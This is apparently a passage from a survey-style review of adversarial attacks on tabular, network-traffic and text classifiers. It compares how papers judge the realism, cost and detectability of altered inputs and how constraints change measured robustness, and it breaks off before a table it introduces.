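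Some of those columns describe the victim's replies, and many experiments hold them fixed. This is right if the attacker keeps doing the same thing and only adjusts its own packets. But an attacker who requests something different gets a different reply, and so can change these columns without being able to choose their values.

The imitation was deliberately crude, and a better one might have worked. Verkerken and colleagues refused to improve it using the measured differences from real traffic, because anyone who has those measurements already has the real traffic. They do accept edited packets as a host-space perturbation if the attacker's host can send them and the test uses what the router then records.

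In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) applied two popular attacks to records of normal and denial-of-service traffic. They suspect that the resulting errors may be "mere distortions" of the traffic classes rather than real weaknesses in the detector. If an altered record no longer describes a flood of requests, "benign" may be a reasonable label for it. They present their results as an initial warning, and the suspicion has not been shown to hold in general.

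The failed imitation fits that suspicion, because three classifiers missed records that did not look like the attack they were meant to represent. The suspicion does not apply to the main experiment, in which the tool was actually trying to log in. In another paper, *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) question whether training on altered features protects a detector against attackers who change the traffic itself.

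### Whether evasion is practical

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) are much more sceptical of evasion in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a draft revised in March 2026. They draw an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's aim into the steps it requires. In one branch, the attacker changes features, which outsiders cannot access. In the other, the attacker changes packets and must keep both the connection and the attack working, handle side effects, and know which features the detector uses. They consider three routes somewhat feasible, but each has a drawback.

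| Route | The catch |
|---|---|
| Changing packets blindly, with no knowledge of the model | The changes may make the traffic easier to detect, and the attacker gets no feedback |
| Inferring the detector's behaviour from response times or processor load | These signals also vary for other reasons, and long observation increases the risk of discovery |
| Training a substitute model and attacking that | The study they examine gives the attacker half of the target's training data |

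They add that even if an attacker learns the model's details, those details may soon be out of date. To test this, they retrained three detectors daily and attacked them with information from the same day, the previous day and two days before. Same-day information reduced a support vector machine's accuracy from 99.8% to 15.0%, but day-old information had no effect on it. Day-old information did still reduce a neural network's accuracy. Under one attack, its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 75.0% with same-day information and to 94.6% with day-old information, when it still missed about 10% of the malicious traffic.

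The title is stronger than the conclusion, in which elShehaby and Matrawy say they do not claim that such attacks cannot harm detectors. Most of their objections also concern an attacker who calculates changes from a model, and who therefore has to learn the features, obtain the model or a substitute, and turn the changes into packets. The attacker in Verkerken and colleagues' experiments does none of this, so both papers can be right about the attacker they study. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly rates attacks that calculate changes from the model as impractical against intrusion detectors, and simple blind changes as the most practical.

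Daily retraining is also a weaker defence against the second attacker, who has no information about the model that could go out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes. Retraining would help against a host-space perturbation if the new data happened to include correctly labelled examples of the variant. The two papers agree that evasion is uncertain. An attacker who changed a setting without feedback would not know whether the detector was one of the 17 failures in the table or one of the exceptions.

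elShehaby and Matrawy regard the padding attack described earlier as one of the most practical in the literature, and say that any attacker who controls network communications could carry it out. Verkerken and colleagues object that its creators added the bytes to stored packets. Larger packets use more bandwidth, so the network might have delivered them in a different order or with different timing, and nobody captured the traffic to check.

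Researchers also disagree about what counts as an adversarial attack. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that an attacker could evade a detector with a completely new malware variant, but that this would defeat the purpose of adversarial attacks, which make small changes. Apruzzese also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which accepts large changes in the features if the attacker produces them by changing what a host does. The missed logins are successful evasions by this later standard, but by the earlier one they show that the classifiers failed to generalise to a new variant.

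## Preserved purpose, cost and plausibility

An altered input may be useless to an attacker because it no longer serves its purpose, costs more than it earns, or alerts somebody who stops the attack. Researchers often call inputs "realistic" if they avoid all three problems, but an input can avoid one and not another. For example, a spam email full of odd spellings still advertises its product and costs almost nothing to send, but any reader can see that something is wrong with it.

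### When a flood stops being a flood

In *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) studied attacks on networks of connected devices. They require an altered flow record to be coherent as well as valid. A coherent record fits the characteristics and purpose of its class of attack.

Vitorino and colleagues give the example of a short denial-of-service attack, which overloads a server with rapid requests. If an alteration raises the shortest gap between packets above the longest gap, the record is invalid. A smaller increase leaves the record valid, but the requests may now arrive too slowly to overload the server. They argue that such a flow is ordinary traffic, so a model that labels it benign is correct. To exclude these records, they cap the shortest gap for this class of attack at the highest value known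 for that class.

That limit is hard to set correctly. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second, so a steady flood overloads it only if the gaps between requests are shorter than 1 millisecond. An attacker who sends a request every 0.2 milliseconds could slow down to one every 0.8 milliseconds and still overload the server, but at one every 2 milliseconds the attack would fail. The flow record doesn't include the server's capacity, so it is not enough to determine where the attack stops working.

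A limit taken from a dataset can reject attacks that work and accept ones that don't. If the slowest flood in the data had a shortest gap of 0.5 milliseconds, the rule would reject the working attack at 0.8 milliseconds. It would also accept a flood with gaps of 0.4 milliseconds, or 2,500 requests a second, which would not overwhelm a server that can answer 3,000. It would even accept a harmless flow with two packets 0.1 milliseconds apart followed by one packet a second, because it checks only the shortest gap.

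Attackers can also divide a flood between many machines, so that each flow is slow but the total still overloads the server. No single flow would do any damage, but "benign" is still the wrong label for every flow, because the purpose belongs to the whole attack and each record describes only part of it.

Small classes make the limits still less reliable. One of Vitorino and colleagues' datasets has 576,884 flows from distributed floods but only 79 from data theft. Their attack software learned each class's ranges and combinations of values from a held-out 30% of the data, so the limits for theft came from about 24 flows, and real theft could easily differ from all of them.

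Where possible, running the altered attack, as Verkerken and colleagues did, is a better way to find out whether it still works. For a flood attack, a researcher can measure whether the server still responds.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, reject the related requirement that an altered input keep its true class. They argue that any feasible input is a threat if it achieves the attacker's goal within the attacker's budget. Both standards exclude the slowed flood, which no longer achieves anything. They can disagree about a loan applicant who temporarily becomes the owner of somebody else's car, because the applicant may now deserve a different label but still gets the loan by manipulating the application. A lender who wants to prevent losses should count this case, while a researcher measuring how often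 the classifier is wrong should count it only if the classifier's new label is wrong.

### What a change costs

Kireev and colleagues propose measuring a change by what it costs the attacker. In one experiment, they used a dataset of about 600,000 financial transactions, let a simulated fraudster change three features, and estimated the price of changing each one. The distances in the table use the encoding of categories described earlier.

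| Change | Features changed | L2 distance | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of device | 1 | 1.41 | $0.10 |
| Type of device and email domain | 2 | 2.00 | $0.30 |
| Type of payment card | 1 | 1.41 | $20.00 |

Changing the device and the email domain moves the record further and alters more features than changing the card, but costs about one sixty-seventh as much. An L2 budget of 1.5, or a limit of one changed feature, would therefore allow the card change but forbid the cheaper change of device and email domain.

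Distances in a single numerical column can mislead too. For a dataset of loan applications, Kireev and colleagues modelled a borrower who pays someone with a perfect credit score of 1 to share their credit. Each payment halves the borrower's distance from a perfect score, so the cost of moving from score x to score x′ is

C × log₂((1 − x) ÷ (1 − x′))

where C is the price of one payment, which they set at $10,000 for illustration. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one payment. Moving from 0.9 to 0.975 takes two, so a change of 0.075 costs twice as much as a change of 0.25. By contrast, the researchers priced a change in the hour of the application at ten cents, so an applicant could move from morning to evening for almost nothing.

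A cost can also depend on the direction of the change, for example when a value is harder to raise than to lower. The costs of several changes add up, which separate limits on each feature would not capture.

Whether a cost is worth paying depends on the gain. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of a successful attack as

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

where g is the gain and c the cost of turning x into x′. The attacker proceeds only if the utility reaches some minimum. Suppose a fraudster must change the card to evade a detector. Paying $20 makes no sense for a $15 fraud, but leaves a profit of $1,980 on a $2,000 one. A fixed budget of $10 would rule out both attacks, and a budget of $30 would allow both.

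The same formula applies to the slowed flood. Once the flood stops overloading the server, the attacker gains nothing, so any cost makes the attack a net loss.

On the transaction data, attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time with a $10 budget and 56.6% with $30, averaged over three models. The $10 budget covers a new device and email domain but not a new card, which is the most expensive change, so roughly four fifths of the successes at $30 did not depend on a new card.

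An ordinary attack success rate also gives every missed fraud the same weight. Suppose one detector misses ten frauds of $20 each and another misses two of $2,000 each. The second has the lower rate, but its operator loses $4,000, compared with $200 for the first.

The weakness of this approach is that the defender has to estimate prices that the attacker usually knows better. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough, because a detector that withstands attackers with low costs will also withstand attackers with higher ones. Their estimates of the attacker's gain are rougher, since they count the whole amount of a loan as gain and ignore anything the applicant repays. They also chose features that do not depend on one another, so their experiments avoid the arithmetic relations that complicate flow records.

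An attacker could include the risk of discovery in the same calculation by subtracting the expected loss from the gain. This requires estimating how likely somebody is to notice the change.

### Noticing an altered row

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) proposes seven properties that should make a change to a table hard to notice. The paper measures the first four numerically and checks the last three by examining altered records.

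| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Proximity | The distance between the original and altered records, using a norm |
| Sparsity | The number of changed features |
| Deviation | The size of the change, given how the columns normally vary together |
| Sensitivity | The changes to numerical features, each divided by that feature's standard deviation and then added up |
| Immutability | Whether fixed features, such as race, keep their values |
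| Feasibility | Whether values stay within a practical range |
| Feature interdependency | Whether related features still agree |

Deviation, the least familiar of these, uses the Mahalanobis distance, √((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ), where V is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of columns varies together. For example, if packets and bytes are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, raising both by 1 gives a deviation of about 1.03. Raising packets by 1 and lowering bytes by 1 gives about 4.47, because flows with more packets usually carry more bytes. The L2 distance is 1.41 in both cases. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* treats deviation as critical because attacks limited only by a norm often produce outliers.

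He et al. ran five attacks against three models on five datasets. No attack had both the highest success rate and the best imperceptibility scores. Against a neural network trained on income data, DeepFool succeeded 84.5% of the time with a mean deviation of 0.286, while the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded 45.2% of the time with a mean deviation of 0.028.

These averages appear to include failed attempts, some of which may have barely changed the record, so a weak attack can look subtle because it fails. When the researchers compared successful inputs with failed ones, the successful inputs tended to have larger changes for the three attacks without a fixed budget.

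Some individual records were plainly wrong. One attack changed a person's age from 80 to 18 but left the age category at "greater than 45", and it raised the number of earlier offences from 0 to 38. Another raised a patient's body mass index from 29.7 to 67.1. An analyst would probably notice these changes, but He and colleagues did not have people judge the records, so their scores are only proxies for what a person would notice.

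Several of the properties also assume that the observer can compare the altered record with the original. A bank employee reading a false loan application has no truthful version to compare it with, and judges it by whether it looks ordinary, however far it is from the truth. Even the deviation property, as defined here, measures change from the original rather than distance from a typical record, so a slightly altered version of an unusual record can score well and still look odd. Immutability, feasibility and interdependency mostly repeat the earlier requirements on validity and the attacker's control. A follow-up paper, *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), used only the four numerical properties, on eleven datasets.

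Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing key challenges of adversarial attacks and defenses in the tabular domain*, do examine whether the altered record looks normal by itself. They use "coherence" for agreement between dependent features, which is closer to validity than to the coherence of Vitorino and colleagues. Their method alters dependent features together to preserve that agreement, and then applies two kinds of check:

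- An anomaly detector compares the altered record with the class that the model assigned to it. If the model labels a malicious flow benign, for example, the detector compares the flow with benign traffic.
- A second check uses SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each feature contributed to a decision, to find inconsistencies in how the model reached its answer.

The first check is stricter than a comparison with the whole dataset, because a flood that has become "benign" might look normal among all recorded traffic, which includes other floods, but unusual among benign flows.

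It also works against the class rule of Vitorino and colleagues. They require an altered flood to resemble other floods, while Itzhakev and colleagues check whether it resembles the traffic the model has mistaken it for. Only records where the two classes overlap can pass both tests. If the classes barely overlap, the attacker has to give up some of the attack's purpose or accept a higher risk of discovery. Both tests are automatic, however, and a person might overlook a record that an anomaly detector flags.

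### Noticing altered text

People can read text directly, so researchers can ask them about it. Two studies, from 2020 and 2023, asked people about text altered by programs that replace individual words. Language models can now rewrite whole passages fluently, so the figures from these studies are best treated as historical.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposed four constraints and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

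| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Compare" becomes "compares" |
| Edit distance | Few characters change | Misspellings and symbols appear throughout |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

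They do not think every attack must meet all four. Someone who shares a pirated document can alter it visibly, because its readers know it is pirated and don't mind. Standards also vary with the setting, and a sentence that is normal in a small child's homework might be suspicious in an academic paper. Even the constraint on meaning has exceptions. If a classifier separates modern from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

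Morris and colleagues tested two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. Human judges rated their agreement that the swaps preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the proposed minimum of 4. In a separate test, judges told TextFooler's sentences from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

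Some of the word swaps changed the correct label. When TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a description of a film, the classifier's output changed from positive to negative. The new output was arguably correct, as it is when a detector labels a slowed flood benign.

The researchers then kept TextFooler's search method but enforced the constraints more strictly. They raised the minimum similarity score for a swapped word from 0.5 to 0.9, required a score of 0.98 for the whole sentence, and added a grammar checker. The next table gives the results against classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018.

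| Dataset | Meaning rating before | After | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

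The attacks' success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Judges also found it harder to identify the altered sentences, and their accuracy on MR fell to 58.8%.

Most of the fall came from the constraints on meaning. Removing the limit on word similarity raised success on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. Similarity scores are imperfect, so the strict limits probably rejected some substitutions that readers would have accepted. A better search or a better measure of meaning might find more successful attacks than the lower figures show.

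TextFooler had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack because it enforced its constraints more loosely. Under the same strict constraints on MR, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 12.0% of the time and TextFooler's 10.6%, but GeneticAttack's search needed about 4,430 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's.

A later, larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews. Nine word-swapping programs had produced the altered ones. In the study, an altered text is valid if people give it the original's label, and natural if they believe a person wrote it. Validity here therefore concerns preserved meaning rather than rules on features.

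Participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts the expected label, compared with 88.8% of the originals. For two of the programs the figure was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative. For another it was 87.5%, nearly as high as for the originals, so swapping words does not always destroy the meaning.

The altered texts did worse on naturalness. Participants judged 60.3% of them to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest. Changing more words made participants more likely to suspect a text but had no measurable effect on whether they gave it the expected label.

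The results for grammar are harder to interpret. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that grammatical errors did not make readers more suspicious, citing suspicion rates of 44.6% for "yes" and 73.0% for "no". But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules. If "yes" meant that it did, readers were more suspicious of texts with errors, as one would expect. A clearer finding is that readers believed the changes had introduced errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while an automatic checker found errors in only 17.7%. This weakens the earlier result of Morris and colleagues, who used the same checker to report zero errors after enforcement.

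Participants also knew that some of the texts were computer-altered, and half of the texts in the first part of the survey were. A moderator reads under different conditions. If 10 messages in 10,000 were altered and a moderator were exactly as suspicious as these participants, the moderator would flag about 6 of the altered messages and about 2,140 ordinary ones. A reader who can often recognise altered text in a survey may therefore be of little use as a safeguard.

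Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that invalid or unnatural texts pose little threat to systems that people check. The argument is stronger for invalid texts than for unnatural ones. Hate speech loses its purpose if nobody understands it as hateful, but it can still hurt readers when the wording is clumsy. In phishing, however, awkward wording may make the victim suspicious, and the attack then fails.

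### Is anyone looking?

How much plausibility matters depends on who sees the input and what they can do about it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attacks into five grades, from most to least restricted, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

| Grade | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person can detect | They found no convincing one |
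| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that must get past both a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam or malware |
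| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" argues that an attacker has to keep a change small only if somebody would notice a larger one and object. People who watch a pirated boxing match will accept a cropped picture. Spammers write messages from scratch, so nobody has an original to compare them with. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

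They also describe an attack in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. If a filter misses 1% of harmful messages and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different harmful messages has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

An experiment on handwritten digits by Gilmer and colleagues supports the point about small changes. They took a defence that had withstood many attacks that made small changes to each pixel. When they altered the background freely but left the digits readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated the defence, after a median of six attempts.

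The claim that no real attack needs invisible changes is harder to establish. Gilmer and colleagues looked for an example and found none, but they describe their scenarios as sketches, and a 2018 search cannot rule out later cases. They accept that subtle changes can help an attacker deny responsibility or keep using an attack longer. Knocking over a stop sign takes little effort, but somebody will soon put it back up. An attack that nobody notices for months might justify much more effort.

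Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, also disagreed with part of the argument. His co-authors treat a higher error rate on ordinary inputs as a sign of weaker security. Goodfellow replied that it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Small calculated changes can reliably produce such errors, so they are useful to an attacker even if larger changes would work too.

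Human reviewers don't always give an attacker a reason to make small changes, so their presence in many systems is only a partial reply to Gilmer and colleagues. The paper's own examples of reviewers include guards, bank tellers and staff who check traffic-camera photographs. Suppose a forger alters a cheque so subtly that only the machine misreads the amount. A teller who looks at the image will see the true amount and can reverse the payment. Similarly, an invisible change to a prohibited picture leaves it just as recognisable to a moderator. Subtlety helps more when the harm is not visible in the input, as with a fraudulent transaction that resembles an ordinary purchase.

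In many systems, people review only the inputs that the classifier has flagged. An intrusion detector, for example, sends alerts to security staff, so they may never see traffic that it wrongly labels benign. Reviewers constrain a successful attack only if they also check some of the inputs that the classifier has accepted, or act on complaints from people who have seen those inputs.

In that case, the attacker can treat an odd appearance as another cost. Suppose reviewers inspect 2% of the transactions that a fraud detector accepts and cancel any that look strange. On a $500 fraud, looking strange costs the attacker an expected $10, so it is not worth spending $20 on a different card to look ordinary. If they inspect half the accepted transactions, the expected loss rises to $250 and the card is worth buying.

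## What constraints do to measured robustness and to training

Adding a constraint can only take options away from an attacker, so it never raises the success rate of the best possible attack. If that attack could fool a detector on 90% of records without constraints, the best attack that obeys them could fool it on at most 90%. Researchers disagree about how much constraints protect a detector, because an experiment measures only the adversarial inputs that one search found. A search designed for images may find few that obey the constraints even when many exist.

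### The argument that constraints protect

In their 2021 work on learned rules, Sheatsley and colleagues asked whether attacks on tabular data break those rules, and whether enforcing them makes a model harder to fool. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard image attack that repeatedly moves every feature a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error. After more than ten steps, at least 60% of the altered records broke a learned rule in both the network and the phishing data, and the highest share was 82%.

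Sheatsley and colleagues then tried to repair these records. A solver could change up to a fifth of the features, starting with those whose values satisfied the fewest rules, until the record complied. On the phishing data, this restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy. They concluded that constrained domains are naturally more robust than images, and that ordinary attacks often make the threat look greater than it is. When they made an attack obey the rules at every step, it sometimes could not leave a small region around the original record. They contrast these small, separate regions with the large, connected space open to an image attacker.

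Much of the apparent robustness may have come from failed repairs. The attack ran PGD and then used a solver to repair the resulting records, and the researchers counted any record the solver could not repair as correctly classified. About 40% of PGD's phishing records fell into this group. The permissive rules were a worst case, since stricter ones would leave an attacker fewer options, but the search was not.

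Their own attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of those CSP records. So the type of search made a large difference even in the original experiments.

### A better-suited attack

Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the phishing test with rules learned in the same way. The table compares their results with the earlier ones, and its last column gives the feasible success rate.

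| Attack | Obeyed the rules before repair | Obeyed the rules after repair | Obeyed the rules and fooled the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, as first reported | 25.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| CSP, as first reported | 80.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| The earlier PGD attack, rebuilt | 2.8% | 89.4% | 32.4% |
| PGD with tuning | 3.3% | 100.0% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 100.0% | 87.6% |

The two original attacks both succeeded on 60% of the records, but they failed on the rest for different reasons. With PGD, the solver failed to repair 40% of the records. With CSP, it repaired all of them, but the network then classified 40% correctly.

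Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute CaFA's higher rate mainly to two choices. It scales each step to the range of the feature, so a column that runs from 0 to 1 and one that runs from 0 to 1,000 move in proportion. It also uses a binary search to find the fewest features that the solver needs to change, which makes the repair less likely to undo the misclassification. Most of CaFA's successes needed no repair, because 77.7% of its records obeyed the rules and fooled the network before the solver ran.

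The comparison is not exact, because Sheatsley and colleagues had not published their code and Ben-Tov and colleagues trained their own networks. The rebuilt PGD attack reached only 32.4%, about half the rate first reported, so implementation details matter.

The rules were also weak, and on the bank data CaFA succeeded much less often when the list of rules was more accurate. The phishing result therefore undermines the earlier evidence that constraints protect against attacks, but it does not show that accurate rules offer little protection.

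### What a low success rate can show

A low feasible success rate is evidence of robustness only if there is good reason to think the search would have found most of the adversarial inputs that exist. Suppose 90% of malicious records have at least one feasible version that evades a detector, and the search finds one for a third of those records. The feasible success rate is 30%. Against a second detector, only 30% of records have such a version, and the search finds one for each of them. The rate is again 30%, although the second detector is much safer. A successful search is easier to interpret, because it proves that a feasible adversarial input exists under the stated rules.

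Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that an earlier gradient attack on tables, which subtracted a penalty for each broken rule, had done badly because of its search. They changed four things and called the result CAPGD:

- It halves the size of its steps when progress stalls.
- Each step keeps some of the movement of the step before.
- It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.
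- After each step, it recalculates every feature that an equation defines, such as a total or an instalment.

They tested five neural-network designs on four datasets, attacking only records from the class an attacker wants to escape, such as phishing addresses, rejected loans and botnet traffic. The next table shows some of the results for robust accuracy, the share of these records that the model still labels correctly after the attack. Like Sheatsley and colleagues, they counted invalid records as correctly classified. The last column shows results for MOEVA, the genetic algorithm from the group's earlier work.

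| Data and model | No attack | Earlier gradient attack | CAPGD | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
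| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The loan model looked immune to the earlier attack, but CAPGD fooled it on almost every record. The botnet data, with 360 rules, are harder to attack. Gradient attacks alone would have made all five botnet detectors look perfectly robust, including TabNet, which the genetic search fooled every time.

When Simonetto and colleagues ran the genetic search for longer, at 1,000 iterations, the accuracy of VIME and RLN also fell to zero. Allowing larger changes to each record made little difference. TabTransformer and STG withstood the longer search, which is better evidence of robustness than withstanding a gradient attack, but a different search algorithm might still succeed.

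CAPGD and the genetic search each succeed on some records where the other fails. Across all the data, CAPGD succeeded on 477 original records where both search-based attacks in the comparison failed, and the genetic search alone succeeded on another 953. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combined the two, running CAPGD first and the slower genetic search only on the records where CAPGD failed. They recommend the combination as a minimum test for any new defence.

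### Filtering afterwards or obeying the rules throughout

An experimenter can let an attack ignore the rules and then discard the invalid results, or make it obey the rules as it searches. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared these protocols on financial data, using the same model, records and limit on the size of changes. They also tested a version that repairs the record after every step, and another that does this and also locks the features an attacker could not change. The table gives the number of altered records, averaged over three runs, that changed the model's decision and obeyed every rule.

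| Data | Ignore the rules, then filter | Repair after each step | Repair and lock features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

An attack that changes the loan columns separately will almost never satisfy the instalment formula by chance, so the filter discards nearly all of its outputs. Recalculating the instalment after each step keeps the formula satisfied. The loan model was equally vulnerable under both protocols, but filtering made successful attacks look extremely rare.

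Locking features increased the number of successes on the loan data, so the search without locking must have missed some possible attacks. The repair step mainly enforced the instalment formula, and about 22% of the repaired records still broke some other rule. Locking the columns that a borrower cannot edit, such as credit-bureau records, probably stopped the attack from breaking those rules, in which case even 2,071 was an underestimate.

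For online payments, locking features had the opposite effect, preventing most of the successful attacks. Zeng and colleagues explain that the attacker could no longer change many of the features the model relied on. Constraints can therefore give substantial protection when they lock the features that matter most to the model. This protection depends on the particular model and attacker, and the existence of rules in the data is not enough to provide it.

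The protocol can also change which model seems best. Zeng and colleagues used a black-box attack to compare a neural network, boosted decision trees and an ensemble of several models. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it still ranked frauds above legitimate payments. For online payments, the neural network scored highest without filtering (0.109) and the trees lowest (0.037). After filtering, the trees scored highest (0.548) and the network lowest (0.432).

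The filtered ranking may be a poor measure of robustness to attacks, however. In the gradient-attack test on the same data, almost none of the records altered to attack the network obeyed the rules, yet the network's filtered score was 0.433, exactly its score on unaltered data. The calculation seems to have replaced each rejected record with the original rather than dropping it. If the black-box test worked the same way, its filtered ranking mostly reflects performance on unaltered payments.

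### How the denominator changes a score

Researchers also have to decide whether to count invalid records in the total. Suppose an attack tries to alter 100 malicious records to evade each of two detectors.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered records that obey the rules | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, records the detector gets wrong | 40 | 15 |
| Feasible success rate, out of 100 attempts | 40% | 15% |
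| Accuracy if invalid records count as correct | 60% | 85% |
| Accuracy on rule-abiding records only | 50% | 25% |

Detector B looks safer than detector A when the score includes every attempt, but less safe when it includes only records that obey the rules. We can't tell from either score whether a better search would have found valid versions of the 80 records for which this one found only invalid versions against detector B.

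Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used the second method in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, which tested whether kernel machines resist attacks better than neural networks. Kernel machines classify an input by its similarity to training examples. For tabular data, the researchers used CaFA and reported accuracy only on the altered records that obeyed the mined rules.

Some of the reported accuracies rise after the attack. On the bank data, under the smallest limit on changes, the neural network's accuracy was 87.8% on the original records and 90.3% on the altered ones before repair. Under the largest limit, one kernel model's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.9%. An attack is supposed to cause errors, so the most likely explanation is that the accuracy after the attack was measured on a different, easier set of records. After repair, both models' accuracy was below the original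 level.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on the phishing and bank data, but less robust on the income data. The rules may exclude different records for each model, so the models may not have been compared on the same records. Which of the two kernel models is more robust also depends on the dataset. After repair, under the smallest limit, one kernel model kept 63.5% accuracy on phishing pages, the neural network kept 42.0%, and the other kernel model kept 31.1%. On the bank data, the order of the two kernel models was reversed.

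Another approach is to count an unrealistic record, but give it less weight. AURORA, a testing tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, gives a model a score from 0 to 100. It subtracts from 100 the average of three percentages:

- how often an attack forces the label it wants
- how often it changes the label at all
- how much accuracy the model loses, relative to its accuracy on unaltered data

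AURORA discounts the first two when altered records are too far from the originals, and adds a penalty for invalid categories. It does not discount the third.

In one test, Silva and colleagues attacked an intrusion detector that labelled 99.3% of 1,000 unaltered records correctly. HopSkipJump, an attack from image research, changed the label of 81.8% of them, partly by writing values as high as 247,739 in columns that can contain only 0 or 1. The discount for infeasible records reduced this rate to 0.12%. A version of the attack that converted its results to valid categories and whole numbers changed 42.9% of the labels, with no discount.

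| Attacks used | Score averaged over attacks | Score for the strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for images | 83 | 73 |
| Adapted to tables or designed for them | 65 | 13 |

A tester who used only the image attacks would rate the detector "robust" even in the worst case. Silva and colleagues warn against this mistake, because results from an unsuitable attack are weak evidence of what a suitable one could do.

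However, the two rows cover different sets of attacks. The second includes A2PM, a method designed for tables, which caused the score of 13. Without it, the published figures would give a worst-case score of about 55. The 73 is also hard to interpret, because almost all of the 27 lost points come from the accuracy component, which AURORA does not discount, so impossible records still lower the score. The averages include an attack that never changed a label, and adding more such attacks would raise the average without making the detector safer.

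### Training on impossible inputs

Developers often try to make a classifier more robust through adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. This requires many altered inputs, and realistic ones are slow to make. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic attack in the same field.

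They therefore tested whether training on unrealistic inputs, which take less computation to generate, would protect a classifier from realistic attacks. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which keeps related columns consistent. For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words, while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced them with supposed synonyms. For Windows malware, they trained on altered feature vectors and tested against AIMED, which modifies actual program files and checks that they still work. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

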